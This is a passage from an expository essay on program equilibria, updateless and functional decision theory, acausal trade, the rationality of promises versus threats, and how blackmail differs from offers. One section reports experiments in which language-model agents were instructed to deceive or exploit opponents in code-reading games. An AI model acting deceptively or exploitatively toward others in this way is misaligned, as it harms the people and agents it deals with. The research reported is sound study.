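Cooperation is only one of the outcomes that programs can sustain. Tennenholtz proved that in a two-player program game, every feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as she can guarantee herself, whatever the other player does, results from some program equilibrium. This is called a *folk theorem*, after a similar result about repeated games. An outcome is feasible if the players can produce it by some choice of moves, which may be random. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, each player can guarantee herself $1,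 because a player who defects never gets less.

The proof extends the program that looks for an exact copy of itself. If the other player's program has the same text, the new program plays the part assigned to its own player. If the text differs, it punishes the other player by making the move that holds her payoff as low as possible.

Some of these equilibria are extortionate. Suppose Row's program defects 60% of the time and cooperates 40% of the time, as long as Column's program always cooperates. If Column's program does anything else, Row's always defects. If Column complies, then

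- Row gets 0.6 × $15 + 0.4 × $10 = $13,
- Column gets 0.6 × $0 + 0.4 × $10 = $4.

If Column resists, she gets at most $1. Taking Row's program as given, she does best to comply.

Row could demand more. If her program defects with probability d and Column complies, she gets 10 + 5d dollars and Column gets 10(1 − d). Column does at least as well by complying as by resisting, as long as d is at most 90%.

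| Row defects | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|
| never | $10 | $10 |
| 30% of the time | $11.50 | $7 |
| 60% of the time | $13 | $4 |
| 90% of the time | $14.50 | $1 |

For any of these outcomes to be an equilibrium, Column's program has to deter Row from departing from the agreed rate. If it always cooperated, Row would switch to always defecting and get $15. In Tennenholtz's construction, Column's program defects if Row submits a different text, so Row would get at most $1 instead of $13. The players could also swap roles, with Column getting $13 and Row getting $4. Mutual defection is an equilibrium too, since defecting is a best response to a program that always defects.

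So reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but does not select the fair outcome. The outcome depends largely on whose program is submitted first. If Column has already submitted FairBot, Row's extortionate program gets her only $1, because FairBot can't prove that Row's program will cooperate. Row would get $10 by submitting FairBot too. But if Row has already submitted her extortionate program, Column gets $4 by complying and only $1 by submitting FairBot. Both players therefore have a reason to commit first, which can lead to a *commitment race*. Some researchers look for *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to the agents' instructions that leave no player worse off however the agents play.

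*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* recounts how later work extended the folk theorem to players who coordinate their random choices. Programs that simulate each other are more robust, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) proves that they can't reach every outcome Tennenholtz's theorem allows unless they share a source of randomness. This limit gives no general reason to expect an equal split.

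Duclaux and colleagues studied selection among eight programs, including FairBot with a length limit. Players received 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 3 and the cooperator −1. The equilibria fell into three groups. Players always cooperate in the first and always defect in the second. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which both cooperate 11/18 of the time and average 1.5 each. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. When they resolved the unsettled pairings the other way, 95.9% did. However, each program makes a definite move against each opponent, so none could make a demand like Row's.

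These results also depend on players accurately observing each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other player observes, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players defect.

### Experiments with language models

Ordinary programs have been poor at analysing each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament that let arbitrary programs read their opponents' source code, the top three finishers ignored the code and played at random. Language models can read code much better. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested several models on 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, asking whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent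 that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% of the time with every name in the code replaced by a random string.

They then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the programs then played ten rounds of a game. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, with a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid.

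All three types did best against the cooperative agents, which lost a moderate amount to the others. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to model a changing population, the plain payoff-maximisers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

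This is weak evidence about program equilibrium, because the programs played ten rounds together and could reward or punish each other without reading any code. They relied on reading code most in the first stage and much less afterward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also warn that the models may have learned about such strategies from their training data.

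Glass's game uses short documents in ordinary English, instead of code, as the players' strategies. One player decides whether to split 60 units equally with another player or take everything. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided what the first player's strategy required. Each of nine strategies was paired with all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 with 78.

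Mirror, which shares with any player that would share with it, scored highest at 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule. Löb's theorem resolves this ambiguity for FairBot, but here the language model judging the game resolved it in favor of sharing. Glass attributes that outcome to the model and not to the strategy.

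The runner-up, at 59.0, was a strategy that also punishes anyone who shares with exploiters. It took everything from four strategies that kept sharing with it even though they could read its document. Another strategy, Chivalry, takes from anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. Glass modelled populations starting from 2,000 random mixtures of strategies, with the more successful strategies strongly displacing the others. In about 80% of these populations, the punishing strategy became established and the unconditional sharers nearly died out. In the other 20%, Chivalry became established and the unconditional sharers survived. The models only interpreted strategies that Glass gave them, so the experiment does not show which strategies the models would choose.

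## Why such agents can keep promises and carry out threats

In the games described so far, neither player sees the other's move before making her own. A promise raises a further problem, because the person who made it may already have what she wanted by the time it falls due. The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city in exchange for $1,000, which she would have to withdraw when they arrive. The driver has no way to make her pay, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

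### Paying after the rescue

Suppose the agent has reached the city. If she follows CDT, she doesn't pay, because paying now can't cause a rescue that has already happened. If she follows EDT, she doesn't pay either. She would take one box in Newcomb's problem, because her choice there is evidence about what is in a closed box. But in the city she already knows that she is safe, so paying would give her no good news and would leave her $1,000 poorer. Both kinds of agent can work this out while they are still in the desert, so neither can honestly say that she will pay, and the driver will probably leave without her.

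An FDT agent pays. The driver's judgement in the desert depends on what the agent's decision function returns in the city, so she considers the two together. If the driver is right 99% of the time about honest and dishonest passengers alike, then

- an agent who would pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990,
- an agent who would not pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

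She is comparing *policies*, rules that fix in advance what an agent does in each situation it might observe. Paying is the better policy even if the driver is right only slightly more than half the time.

Many people would pay out of gratitude or to protect their reputation, and a CDT agent can count guilt and a damaged reputation as consequences of not paying. In the example, the agent cares about none of these things, and the question is whether it still has a reason to pay.

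### When the agent can see the money

The same behaviour looks stranger in Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, where both boxes are transparent. The predictor adds the million only if she forecasts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who sees both full gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by leaving the $1,000, so according to CDT and EDT she should take both.

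Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people who consider this problem agree. But they argue that it is equivalent to the hitchhiker's problem, where many people think the agent should pay. In both problems, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she predicts that the agent will then give up $1,000. They suggest that intuitions differ because dying in the desert is vivid, and because refusing to pay someone who saved your life is a betrayal.

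The theories disagree about what an observation is for. CDT and EDT agents use it to update their probabilities. Once they see the million, they are certain that it is there, and they remain certain whichever act they consider. An FDT agent uses the observation to identify which output she is choosing, namely what her function returns when its input is "both boxes full". That output also affects whether she gets to see a full box. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw that the million was missing. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time,

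- returning "one box" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q,
- returning "both boxes" is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q.

If q is 1, as it should be, these come to $990,010 and $11,000. So she takes one box and leaves $1,000 she could have had.

This calculation is odd because, when she considers taking both boxes, she imagines that the million would probably be missing, although she can see it. A causal theorist will say that she is ignoring what she knows. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who would take both boxes almost never see a full one. As in the original problem, causal theorists can accept that a disposition to leave the $1,000 is profitable and still deny that someone who can see the million has a reason to leave it.

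Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to take one box if someone warned them about the problem in advance, and it seems wasteful to need a binding device for something you could just do. They add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, because she would take one box if she couldn't see the money, whereas an FDT agent never expects to lose by learning something.

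Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (2009), which Yudkowsky and Soares count among the forerunners of FDT, turns this way of choosing into a general rule. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best before her observations, even when they show that another act would now pay more. In symbols, she chooses the policy π that maximises

sum over possible worlds w of P(w) × utility of following π in w

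where P stands for the probabilities she had at the start. When she observes something, she looks up what π tells her to do and does it. She does not recalculate which policy is best. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they too prefer a version of FDT that chooses between policies, although it makes a difference only in certain problems with several agents.

One difficulty is deciding which probabilities to start from. A puzzle states them, but a real person already knows a great deal about her situation by the time she starts thinking about policies, and it isn't obvious how much of that knowledge she should set aside.

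### Promises between parties that never meet

*Acausal trade* is acausal cooperation in which each agent does what it predicts the other wants. Unlike the driver and the hitchhiker, the agents don't talk to each other, and each may lack direct evidence that the other exists. LessWrong's article on the subject describes both agents as committing to cooperate, each with reason to think that the other is doing the same. They don't have to be similar or have the same goals.

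In the article's example, one agent mostly needs time and another mostly needs space. Either might be in a universe with plenty of one and little of the other. If the agent that needs time is in a universe with plenty of space, it can achieve little for itself, but it can run the other agent's program, which will achieve a lot there. The other agent can do the same in a universe with plenty of time. Both expect to do better if each has a policy of helping the other than if neither does.

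According to the article, if one agent were going to back out at the last moment, a good enough predictor would foresee this and not help. In the article's account, trade also requires each side to be able to do something worthwhile for the other.

Acausal trade is also riskier than the hitchhiker's bargain. The hitchhiker pays only after the driver has rescued her, whereas an acausal trader never finds out whether her partner did his part. Suppose that the giver of a favour loses 4 units of value and the recipient gains 10. A partner who exists does you a favour with probability 90% if you have a policy of doing favours for him, and 10% if you don't. If e is the probability that he exists, the policy gains you e × (0.9 − 0.1) × 10 = 8e on average and you lose 4 every time, so it is worthwhile only if e is above 50%. LessWrong's article suggests that agents would adjust the effort they put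 into a favour to the probability that the partner exists.

### The same calculation for threats

The driver's prediction gives the hitchhiker a reason to pay even after paying no longer benefits her. An agent may have a similar reason to carry out a threat if someone can predict whether the agent would do so.

Suppose you want another person to do something that is worth g to you. You can promise to reward her if she complies or threaten to punish her if she doesn't. Either way, following through reduces your payoff by c. She complies with probability a if she knows that you would follow through, and b if she knows that you wouldn't.

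If you keep your promises, you get g and pay c whenever she complies, so you expect a(g − c). If you break them, you expect bg. Keeping promises is the better policy when

(a − b)g > ac

If you carry out your threats, you get g when she complies and pay c when she doesn't, so you expect ag − (1 − a)c. If your threats are empty, you again expect bg. Carrying out threats is the better policy when

(a − b)g > (1 − a)c

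The left side, which is the same in both cases, is what you gain from her being more likely to comply. The right side is what you expect to lose by following through.

Take g = 10, c = 4, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. The extra compliance is worth 8, compared with an expected cost of 3.6 for keeping promises and 0.4 for carrying out threats. Both policies are worthwhile, and the threat earns more (8.6 on average, against 5.4 for the promise). Now suppose that she never complies, so that a = b = 0. A policy of keeping promises costs nothing, because no promise ever falls due. A policy of carrying out threats costs 4 every time. This table shows the average payoffs, with b = 10% in the first three rows and b = 0 in the last:

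| Chance that she complies if you follow through | Keeping promises | Carrying out threats | Not following through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.4 | 8.6 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1 |
| 0% | 0 | −4 | 0 |

With b at 10%, keeping promises is worthwhile when a is above about 17%, and carrying out threats is worthwhile when a is above about 36%. Agents bear a loss when their promises succeed, because they then have to honour them, and when their threats fail, because they then have to carry them out. The philosopher David Gauthier draws the same contrast in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He links it to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which Daniel Klein later formalised.

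Both inequalities hold only if a is greater than b. If the other person can't tell what kind of agent you are, your policy can't influence her, and following through only makes you worse off. A CDT agent reaches the same conclusion even when the other person can tell, because the agent decides after the other person has acted. By then, the only choice left is whether to lose c. Morris and Ripstein argue more generally that a theory of choice based only on future consequences seems to make all commitments irrational or empty.

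### The paradox of deterrence

Philosophers debated such threats during the Cold War, with nuclear retaliation as their main example. Gregory Kavka discussed them in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) and later in his book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*. The book describes a nation, N, that sees the threat of retaliation as its only reliable way to prevent a nuclear attack by its rival. N is confident that the threat will work if it really intends to retaliate, and fears that its rival would discover a bluff through leaks or spies. But N also recognises that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if the rival attacked anyway.

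The philosopher David Lewis, who had defended taking both of Newcomb's boxes, discussed the paradox of deterrence in *Devil's Bargains* (1984). It seems that an agent may be right to form the intention to retaliate but wrong to act on it. Lewis attributes to Anthony Kenny, among others, the view that the agent should not form the intention. Gauthier responded that the agent should form it and should retaliate if deterrence fails.

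Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) removes the war and the moral question. As Gauthier retells it, a wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions, and whether you actually drink the toxin won't affect the money.

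You would gladly be ill for a day in exchange for a million dollars. But in the morning you will either already have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Kavka thought drinking couldn't be rational. If you know this, and know that you are rational, you can't sincerely intend to drink, so you don't get the money. Your position is like the hitchhiker's, except that nobody benefits when you drink.

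Gauthier thinks that you should drink. He imagines having someone tie you to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. If this were the only way to convince the scholar, the money would be worth a bad night as well as a day's illness. Deciding to drink gets you the same money without the bad night. A critic can accept that this would be better and still deny that you can do it, because without the straps you could change your mind in the morning.

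### Gauthier's argument for keeping assurances

Gauthier's main example, adapted from David Hume, is about two farmers. Your crops will be ready next week and your neighbour's a week later, and each of you would benefit from the other's help. She will help only if she expects you to help in return. But you are about to sell your farm and retire to Florida, so you have no reputation to protect, and you don't care about her. Once she has helped you, you would do better not to help her. She knows this, so you both harvest alone and end up worse off than if you had helped each other.

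You are a poor liar, so you need to give her a sincere assurance. Gauthier argues that you can't do this if you believe you will have sufficient reason not to help when the time comes. The problem remains even if honouring the assurance looks rational now, because you can foresee that it will look irrational later.

Another suggestion is that it would be rational to make yourself irrational by convincing yourself of a false theory about what you have reason to do. Gauthier admits that this position is consistent. But it means that rational deliberation defeats its own purpose, and he thinks we should prefer an account on which it doesn't. On his account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance.

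You don't have to honour every assurance, however. If you promised to meet someone for a trivial reason and then remembered that you needed the time to prepare for an important interview, you could break the promise. Gauthier's test is whether honouring the assurance leaves you better off than if you had never given it. Suppose you offered $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50. If it is worth $100 to you, you should still pay, because you have done no worse than if you had made no offer. People would not deal with you if they knew you went back on any offer you later found too generous.

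### What happened to his defence of threats

In 1984, Gauthier defended carrying out failed threats in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*. He later summarised the view as a calculation that an agent makes before threatening, weighing the benefit if the threat works and the loss if it fails by their probabilities. If the threat fails, the agent reviews the calculation and carries out the threat if the calculation was sound given what the agent knew at the time. This is in effect the inequality for threats derived above. Brams and Kilgour objected that such a calculation makes sense only when a prior commitment guarantees that the threatener will carry out the threat, whereas Gauthier claimed that a rational agent needs no such guarantee.

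In *Assure and Threaten*, he gave up the 1984 argument. He now imagines that you and a neighbouring farmer share a lane to the public road. You have always maintained the shared part together, but she plans to stop contributing because she knows that you will have to maintain it anyway. You threaten to let it fall into disrepair. If she ignores you, carrying out the threat leaves you with no usable lane. If you had never made the threat, you would have maintained the lane alone, which you prefer to having no usable lane. So carrying out the threat fails the test that keeping the assurance to help with the harvest passes.

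In the example with g = 10 and c = 4, someone who keeps a promise ends up with 6 and someone who carries out a failed threat ends up with −4, while each could have expected 1 without any commitment. Gauthier explains that when you have to keep your promise, everything has gone as you hoped, but when your threat fails, you learn that making it was a mistake, even if it was a reasonable gamble. He concludes that a rational agent would not carry out such a threat and therefore can't sincerely make it.

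But the new test also rules out some useful assurances. In an example from Gauthier, if you and your neighbour help each other, you end up with 8 with probability 80% and nothing with probability 20%. Without her help you get 5. Exchanging help is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to you on average, so you want to assure her that you will return hers. But if you are unlucky, you would have done better without the assurance, so by the test you should break it. The only promise you can make is therefore to return her help if you are lucky. She gets 10 if you return her help and nothing if you don't, so this promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her. She gets 9 by not helping, so she refuses. You end up with 5 and she ends up with 9, when an unconditional promise would have given you 6.4 on average and her 10. An updateless agent makes the unconditional promise and keeps it even if the agent is unlucky.

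Gauthier thought it was too limiting to test only single commitments, so he extended the test to policies. A company might have a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut prices. One act of retaliation may lose money, even counting its effect on the company's reputation. But the company may still be better off than if it had never had the policy, and if so, Gauthier says, it should retaliate. The extended test therefore permits carrying out some threats that have failed. With the numbers above, ten threats would on average gain 90 from nine successes and lose 4 from one failure, whereas ten empty threats would gain 10.

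The exceptions are what Gauthier calls *apocalyptic* threats, which would bring disaster on the threatener, as nuclear retaliation would. Suppose that a threat works 99.99% of the time and that you would lose 10,000 by carrying it out, with g and b as before. The expected loss is 1 and the extra compliance is worth about 9, so on Gauthier's 1984 view you should carry it out. On his 1994 view, you should carry it out only if the policy as a whole still leaves you better off, and even a hundred earlier successes would have gained you only 1,000 to set against the loss of 10,000.

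### Whether this separates promises from threats

The 1994 test gives a principled reason to keep a promise that has brought you what you wanted and to drop a single threat that has failed, but no general reason to keep promises and drop threats. Gauthier says that once he includes policies, his account doesn't sharply divide promises from threats. He adds that threats might be altogether irrational in a world of fully rational people, but he doesn't pursue the idea.

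FDT and updateless agents have even less reason to treat promises and threats differently. Yudkowsky and Soares name *Assure and Threaten* as a forerunner of their theory, but an agent who chooses the policy that looked best at the start doesn't ask whether she now regrets making a commitment. If a threat has a 90% chance of working, she will carry it out when it fails, even if it is the only threat she ever makes. If the chance of failure is small enough, she will even carry out an apocalyptic threat. Gauthier considered this view and rejected it, because such an agent knowingly continues on a course that is leading her to disaster. Her defenders can reply that agents like her rarely face that outcome, and that an agent who wouldn't follow through can't make the threat in the first place. Gauthier and these defenders disagree about whether to judge an act by what the agent knew when she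 adopted the policy or by what she knows when she acts.

Parfit (2001) argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He points out that being disposed to fulfil our threats could be in our interests, just as being trustworthy could. If the benefit of having a disposition made it rational to act on it, it would therefore be rational to carry out threats. Parfit was objecting to Gauthier's earliest view, which the 1994 test replaced. His argument applies more directly to FDT agents, who would accept the conclusion about threats that he meant as an objection.

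Duncan MacIntosh also thinks that promises and threats are either both rational or both irrational. In a 2013 article in *Ethics*, he argues that both versions of Gauthier's theory fail to make either of them rational. In his view, the correct theory makes both rational by having the agent change what she wants. A prisoner who would benefit from giving an assurance should come to care more about keeping promises than about spending less time in jail. She can then keep her word without acting against her preferences. By the same reasoning, someone making a threat has a reason to acquire a desire to retaliate.

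*Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) examines Gauthier's argument about dispositions in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier compared *straightforward maximisers*, who always choose the act with the best expected outcome, with *constrained maximisers*, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate. Suppose everyone can see everyone else's disposition, and a proportion p of other people are constrained maximisers. If mutual cooperation pays each person $10 and mutual defection pays each $1, a constrained maximiser expects 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p dollars, which is more than a straightforward maximiser's $1 unless p is zero.

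Mintoff points out a gap in this argument. Two people who will each cooperate only if they expect the other to may not cooperate, because each may wait for the other. The two FairBots avoid this problem because each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

He also objects that Gauthier treats p as fixed. Gauthier has people take into account that others are choosing too when they choose whether to cooperate, but has them treat everyone else's disposition as given when they choose their own. The same objection applies to the two inequalities above, which treat a and b as fixed facts about the other person. She can also choose a policy, such as ignoring threats. If she would ignore them whatever the threatener's policy, a is no greater than b, and the threatener gains nothing by carrying them out and loses c.

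## How a threat differs from an offer

An agent who wants to accept good trades and ignore threats has to be able to tell them apart. A threat can't be defined simply as a commitment to do something the other party wants to avoid unless she complies, because that would include a baker's refusal to give bread to people who don't pay. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out, any ordinary offer has the same structure as a threat. For example, "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

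There are three obvious tests for whether a proposal is a threat:

- **Baseline test:** refusing would leave the target worse off than she would have been under some baseline.
- **Purpose test:** the proposer would not do the harmful act except to influence the target.
- **Cost test:** the proposer would lose by carrying out the harmful act.

### Worse off than what?

Most philosophical work on the baseline test goes back to Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion", which takes the baseline to be the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The test compares the outcome the target likes less with this baseline. A robber who will hurt you if you keep your wallet is making a threat, because normally nobody hurts you for keeping it. A travel agent who won't give you a holiday unless you pay is making an offer, because that is normal.

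The philosopher Hillel Steiner put the comparison into symbols. Let a be the value to the target of complying, b the value of refusing, and n the value of what would have happened if nobody had made the proposal. Then

- an offer has a > b = n,
- a threat has n > a > b,
- a "throffer", which combines the two, has a > n > b.

"Work for me at double pay, or I'll burn down your shop" is a throffer, an offer combined with a threat. *Coercive Offers* objects that people can also make offers that aren't worth accepting, so b can be greater than a.

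A bigger problem is that "normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. One day the owner proposes to skip the next day's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner owes the slave. Nozick uses whichever baseline the target prefers, so he counts the proposal as a threat.

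This solution doesn't always select the moral baseline. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now also demands that the addict perform a disagreeable task. The dealer presumably has no duty to sell drugs, so by the moral baseline the proposal is an offer. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, and compared with that the proposal is a threat.

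Michael Gorr argued that if the target's preferences settle these cases, they should settle all of them. But customers would prefer free electricity, so on this view a company that cuts off people who don't pay would be threatening them. Gorr accepts some results of this kind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith proposes to change his habits for a fee, which is coercive on Gorr's account.

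Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick's baseline for a different reason. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, Frankfurt's example was a merchant who raises his prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant is only making them a worse offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out the proposer's contribution. This is close to asking what would have happened with no contact between the two, and it gives plausible answers for both the merchant and the slave owner. But suppose a passer-by will rescue a drowning child only if the parents pay him $1,000. Without him the child would have drowned, so by this baseline he is making an offer, but anyone who thinks he has a duty to rescue the child will see a threat.

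Alan Wertheimer's baseline is how well off the target *ought* to be, which often depends on whether the proposer would violate her rights. This handles the drowning child case but has trouble with blackmail. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) describes someone who asks a celebrity for money to keep an embarrassing secret. If he is free to publish the secret and to sell information, it is hard to see why he may not sell the celebrity his silence. Kiener, in *Coercion*, reports one reply: a legitimate act can become illegitimate when someone attaches an unrelated demand to it, such as threatening to report a person's crimes unless he joins a clinical trial.

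### Four hard cases

The purpose and cost tests don't depend on what is normal or owed, but they have some surprising results. Suppose a collector would pay up to £1,000 for an item worth £9 to its owner. The owner insists on £900 and turns down £500. Refusing costs her £491, and she does it only to get a better price, so by both tests she is making a threat. Turning down £5 would not be a threat, because she would lose nothing by it and would do it anyway.

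Workers on strike also lose money, and they stop work only to influence their employer. A claimant who offers to settle out of court is different if she expects to gain by suing and would have sued anyway. She counts as a trader by both tests, even though the defendant would be better off if she didn't exist.

The fourth case is the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. An offer of $1 therefore amounts to "take $1 or get nothing". The proposer does nothing further if she refuses, so by the purpose and cost tests he isn't threatening her. But a responder who commits to rejecting $1 is making a threat, because rejecting it costs her $1 and she would do it only to get a larger share.

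| Proposal | Compared with no contact | Compared with normal conduct | Compared with what the parties owe | Purpose and cost tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner turns down £500 | Offer | Offer, unless she usually charges less | Offer | Threat |
| Workers strike for higher pay | Offer | Threat | Depends on their contract | Threat |
| Claimant would sue anyway | Threat | Offer | Offer, if the claim is good | Offer |
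| Player offers $1 out of $10 | Offer | Threat, if people usually split evenly | Depends on who has a claim to the money | Offer |

No two columns agree on all four cases. Wertheimer thought several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on the question at issue. That is reasonable for a judge deciding whether a contract is valid, but it gives an agent no general rule for deciding what to ignore.

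The purpose and cost tests usually agree, because if you would do something only to influence someone, doing it for any other reason would usually leave you worse off. Ellsberg (1968) says in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that carrying out a threat as a rule leaves the threatener worse off, which is why he has trouble making it believable. But someone who knows a stranger's secret might lose nothing by posting it online, and still not bother unless he hoped to be paid for his silence. If he demands money not to post it, that is a threat by the purpose test but not by the cost test. If he would otherwise sell the secret to a newspaper, the demand isn't a threat by either test, though most people would still call it blackmail.

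For an agent choosing a policy, the purpose test seems the most relevant of the three. If people harm you only to influence you, they have less reason to do it when they know it won't work. But a claimant who would have sued anyway will sue however firmly you refuse to settle. However, the test depends on what the proposer would otherwise have done, which he has an incentive to misrepresent. If Smith bought his television to get Jones to pay him to turn it off, he will claim that he bought it to watch.

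### The baron and the countess

Armstrong (2010), in *The Blackmail Equation*, presents a model of blackmail that he learned from Yudkowsky. A baron and a countess have had an affair. The baron demands money and says he will reveal the affair if she doesn't pay, although this would hurt him as much as her. The payoffs are:

| | The countess pays | The countess doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **The baron stays silent** | 10 for him, −10 for her | 0 each |
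| **The baron reveals the affair** | −90 for him, −110 for her | −100 each |

This is a threat by all three tests. In Steiner's terms, n is 0, a is −10 and b is −100.

The baron chooses between tactics, each of which specifies what he does if she pays and what he does if she doesn't. When he considers a tactic, he assumes that the countess knows he has adopted it and makes her best reply:

| Tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Her best reply | Result (baron, countess) |
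|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveal | Pay | 10, −10 |
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |

The baron does best with blackmail. Since his victim pays, he never has to reveal the affair, so it doesn't matter how much revealing it would hurt him. Armstrong says the baron could also threaten to burn down his own palace, as long as he can commit to it.

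For this to work, Armstrong lists four conditions:

1. The baron acts after the countess, so she can't react to what he does.
2. The baron acts after the countess, so he can react to what she does.
3. He can commit to a particular tactic in advance.
4. She finds the commitment plausible.

If the baron and the countess are programs that can read each other's code, the timing matters less than how each one treats the other's choice. The baron chooses a tactic that depends on what she does, while she takes his tactic as fixed and chooses only whether to pay. Yudkowsky called the baron's position a *superior epistemic vantage*. Two agents can't both have it over each other, because each would have to be right in thinking that the other takes its choice as fixed. Newcomb's predictor has it over the player. The countess's brother could also have it over the baron, if he could commit to shooting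 the baron for blackmailing her.

Nothing in the story stops the countess from committing never to pay, but the model doesn't include that option.

None of the four conditions refers to harm, and the model also fits the owner who wants £900. Suppose the collector can bid £900 or £500. If the owner would accept either, the collector bids £500 and she gains £491. If she commits to accepting only £900, he bids £900 because that leaves him £100 better off than no sale, and she gains £891. She needs the same four conditions as the baron. So the model shows how a commitment can extract a concession, but it doesn't distinguish blackmail from hard bargaining.

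### Whether the label is needed

Stuart Armstrong returned to the problem three years later in *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013). He wanted decision theories that resist blackmail but can still negotiate, and he admitted that he had great trouble defining blackmail without a status quo. In the comments, Oscar Cunningham argued that blackmail and trade are both problems of dividing a gain.

We can apply his argument to the baron's payoffs. If the affair becomes public, both have −100. Compared with that outcome, each gains 100 if the baron stays silent and the countess doesn't pay, for a total of 200. If she pays, he gains 110 and she gains 90. The even split is a *Schelling point*, an outcome that people can settle on without discussion because it stands out. The countess is insisting on her half when she refuses to pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also finds that extortion and bargaining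 over gains from trade have the same payoff structure, and looks for differences elsewhere, such as in how a threat affects what other people do later.

Another commenter, wedrifid, concluded that calling something blackmail is "what the decision to defect in an ultimatum game feels like from the inside". Vladimir Nesov found this satisfactory. He had earlier suggested that the word just expresses a feeling that one shouldn't cooperate. If so, "don't give in to blackmail" is poor advice, because you have to work out whether to give in to something before you can call it blackmail.

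An agent who picks the best policy doesn't need to classify a proposal as a threat or an offer. She compares how others would treat her if she were known to agree to it with how they would treat her if she were known to refuse, and she refuses if being known to refuse would leave her better off. She can apply this procedure to both the baron and the owner who wants £900 without deciding what counts as normal.

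Comparing policies has an advantage, because people can manipulate baselines. A slave owner could beat his slave every day just so that sparing him a beating would look like an offer. An agent that compares policies can ask whether the owner would have started the beatings if he had known that they would get him nothing.

It also helps with offers that are harmless by the no-contact baseline but have terrible terms. Armstrong imagines that someone owns an object that can save your civilisation and has committed to accepting no less than 99.9% of the civilisation's value for it. You are no worse off than if you had never met him. Yudkowsky classed this as a problem of dividing gains from trade, but thought it was partly similar in structure to blackmail, because in both one party gains by committing first. This doesn't settle how to answer such an offer, but an agent that ignored only "threats"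 would have no reason to resist it.

However, the policy view still needs a baseline, which is what the other party would do if you were known to refuse. This is often harder to find out than what usually happens. Yudkowsky relied on it when he said that a blackmailer who would lose by publishing letters wouldn't bother if the target ignored such threats. Finding this baseline amounts to applying the purpose test as one step in a calculation.

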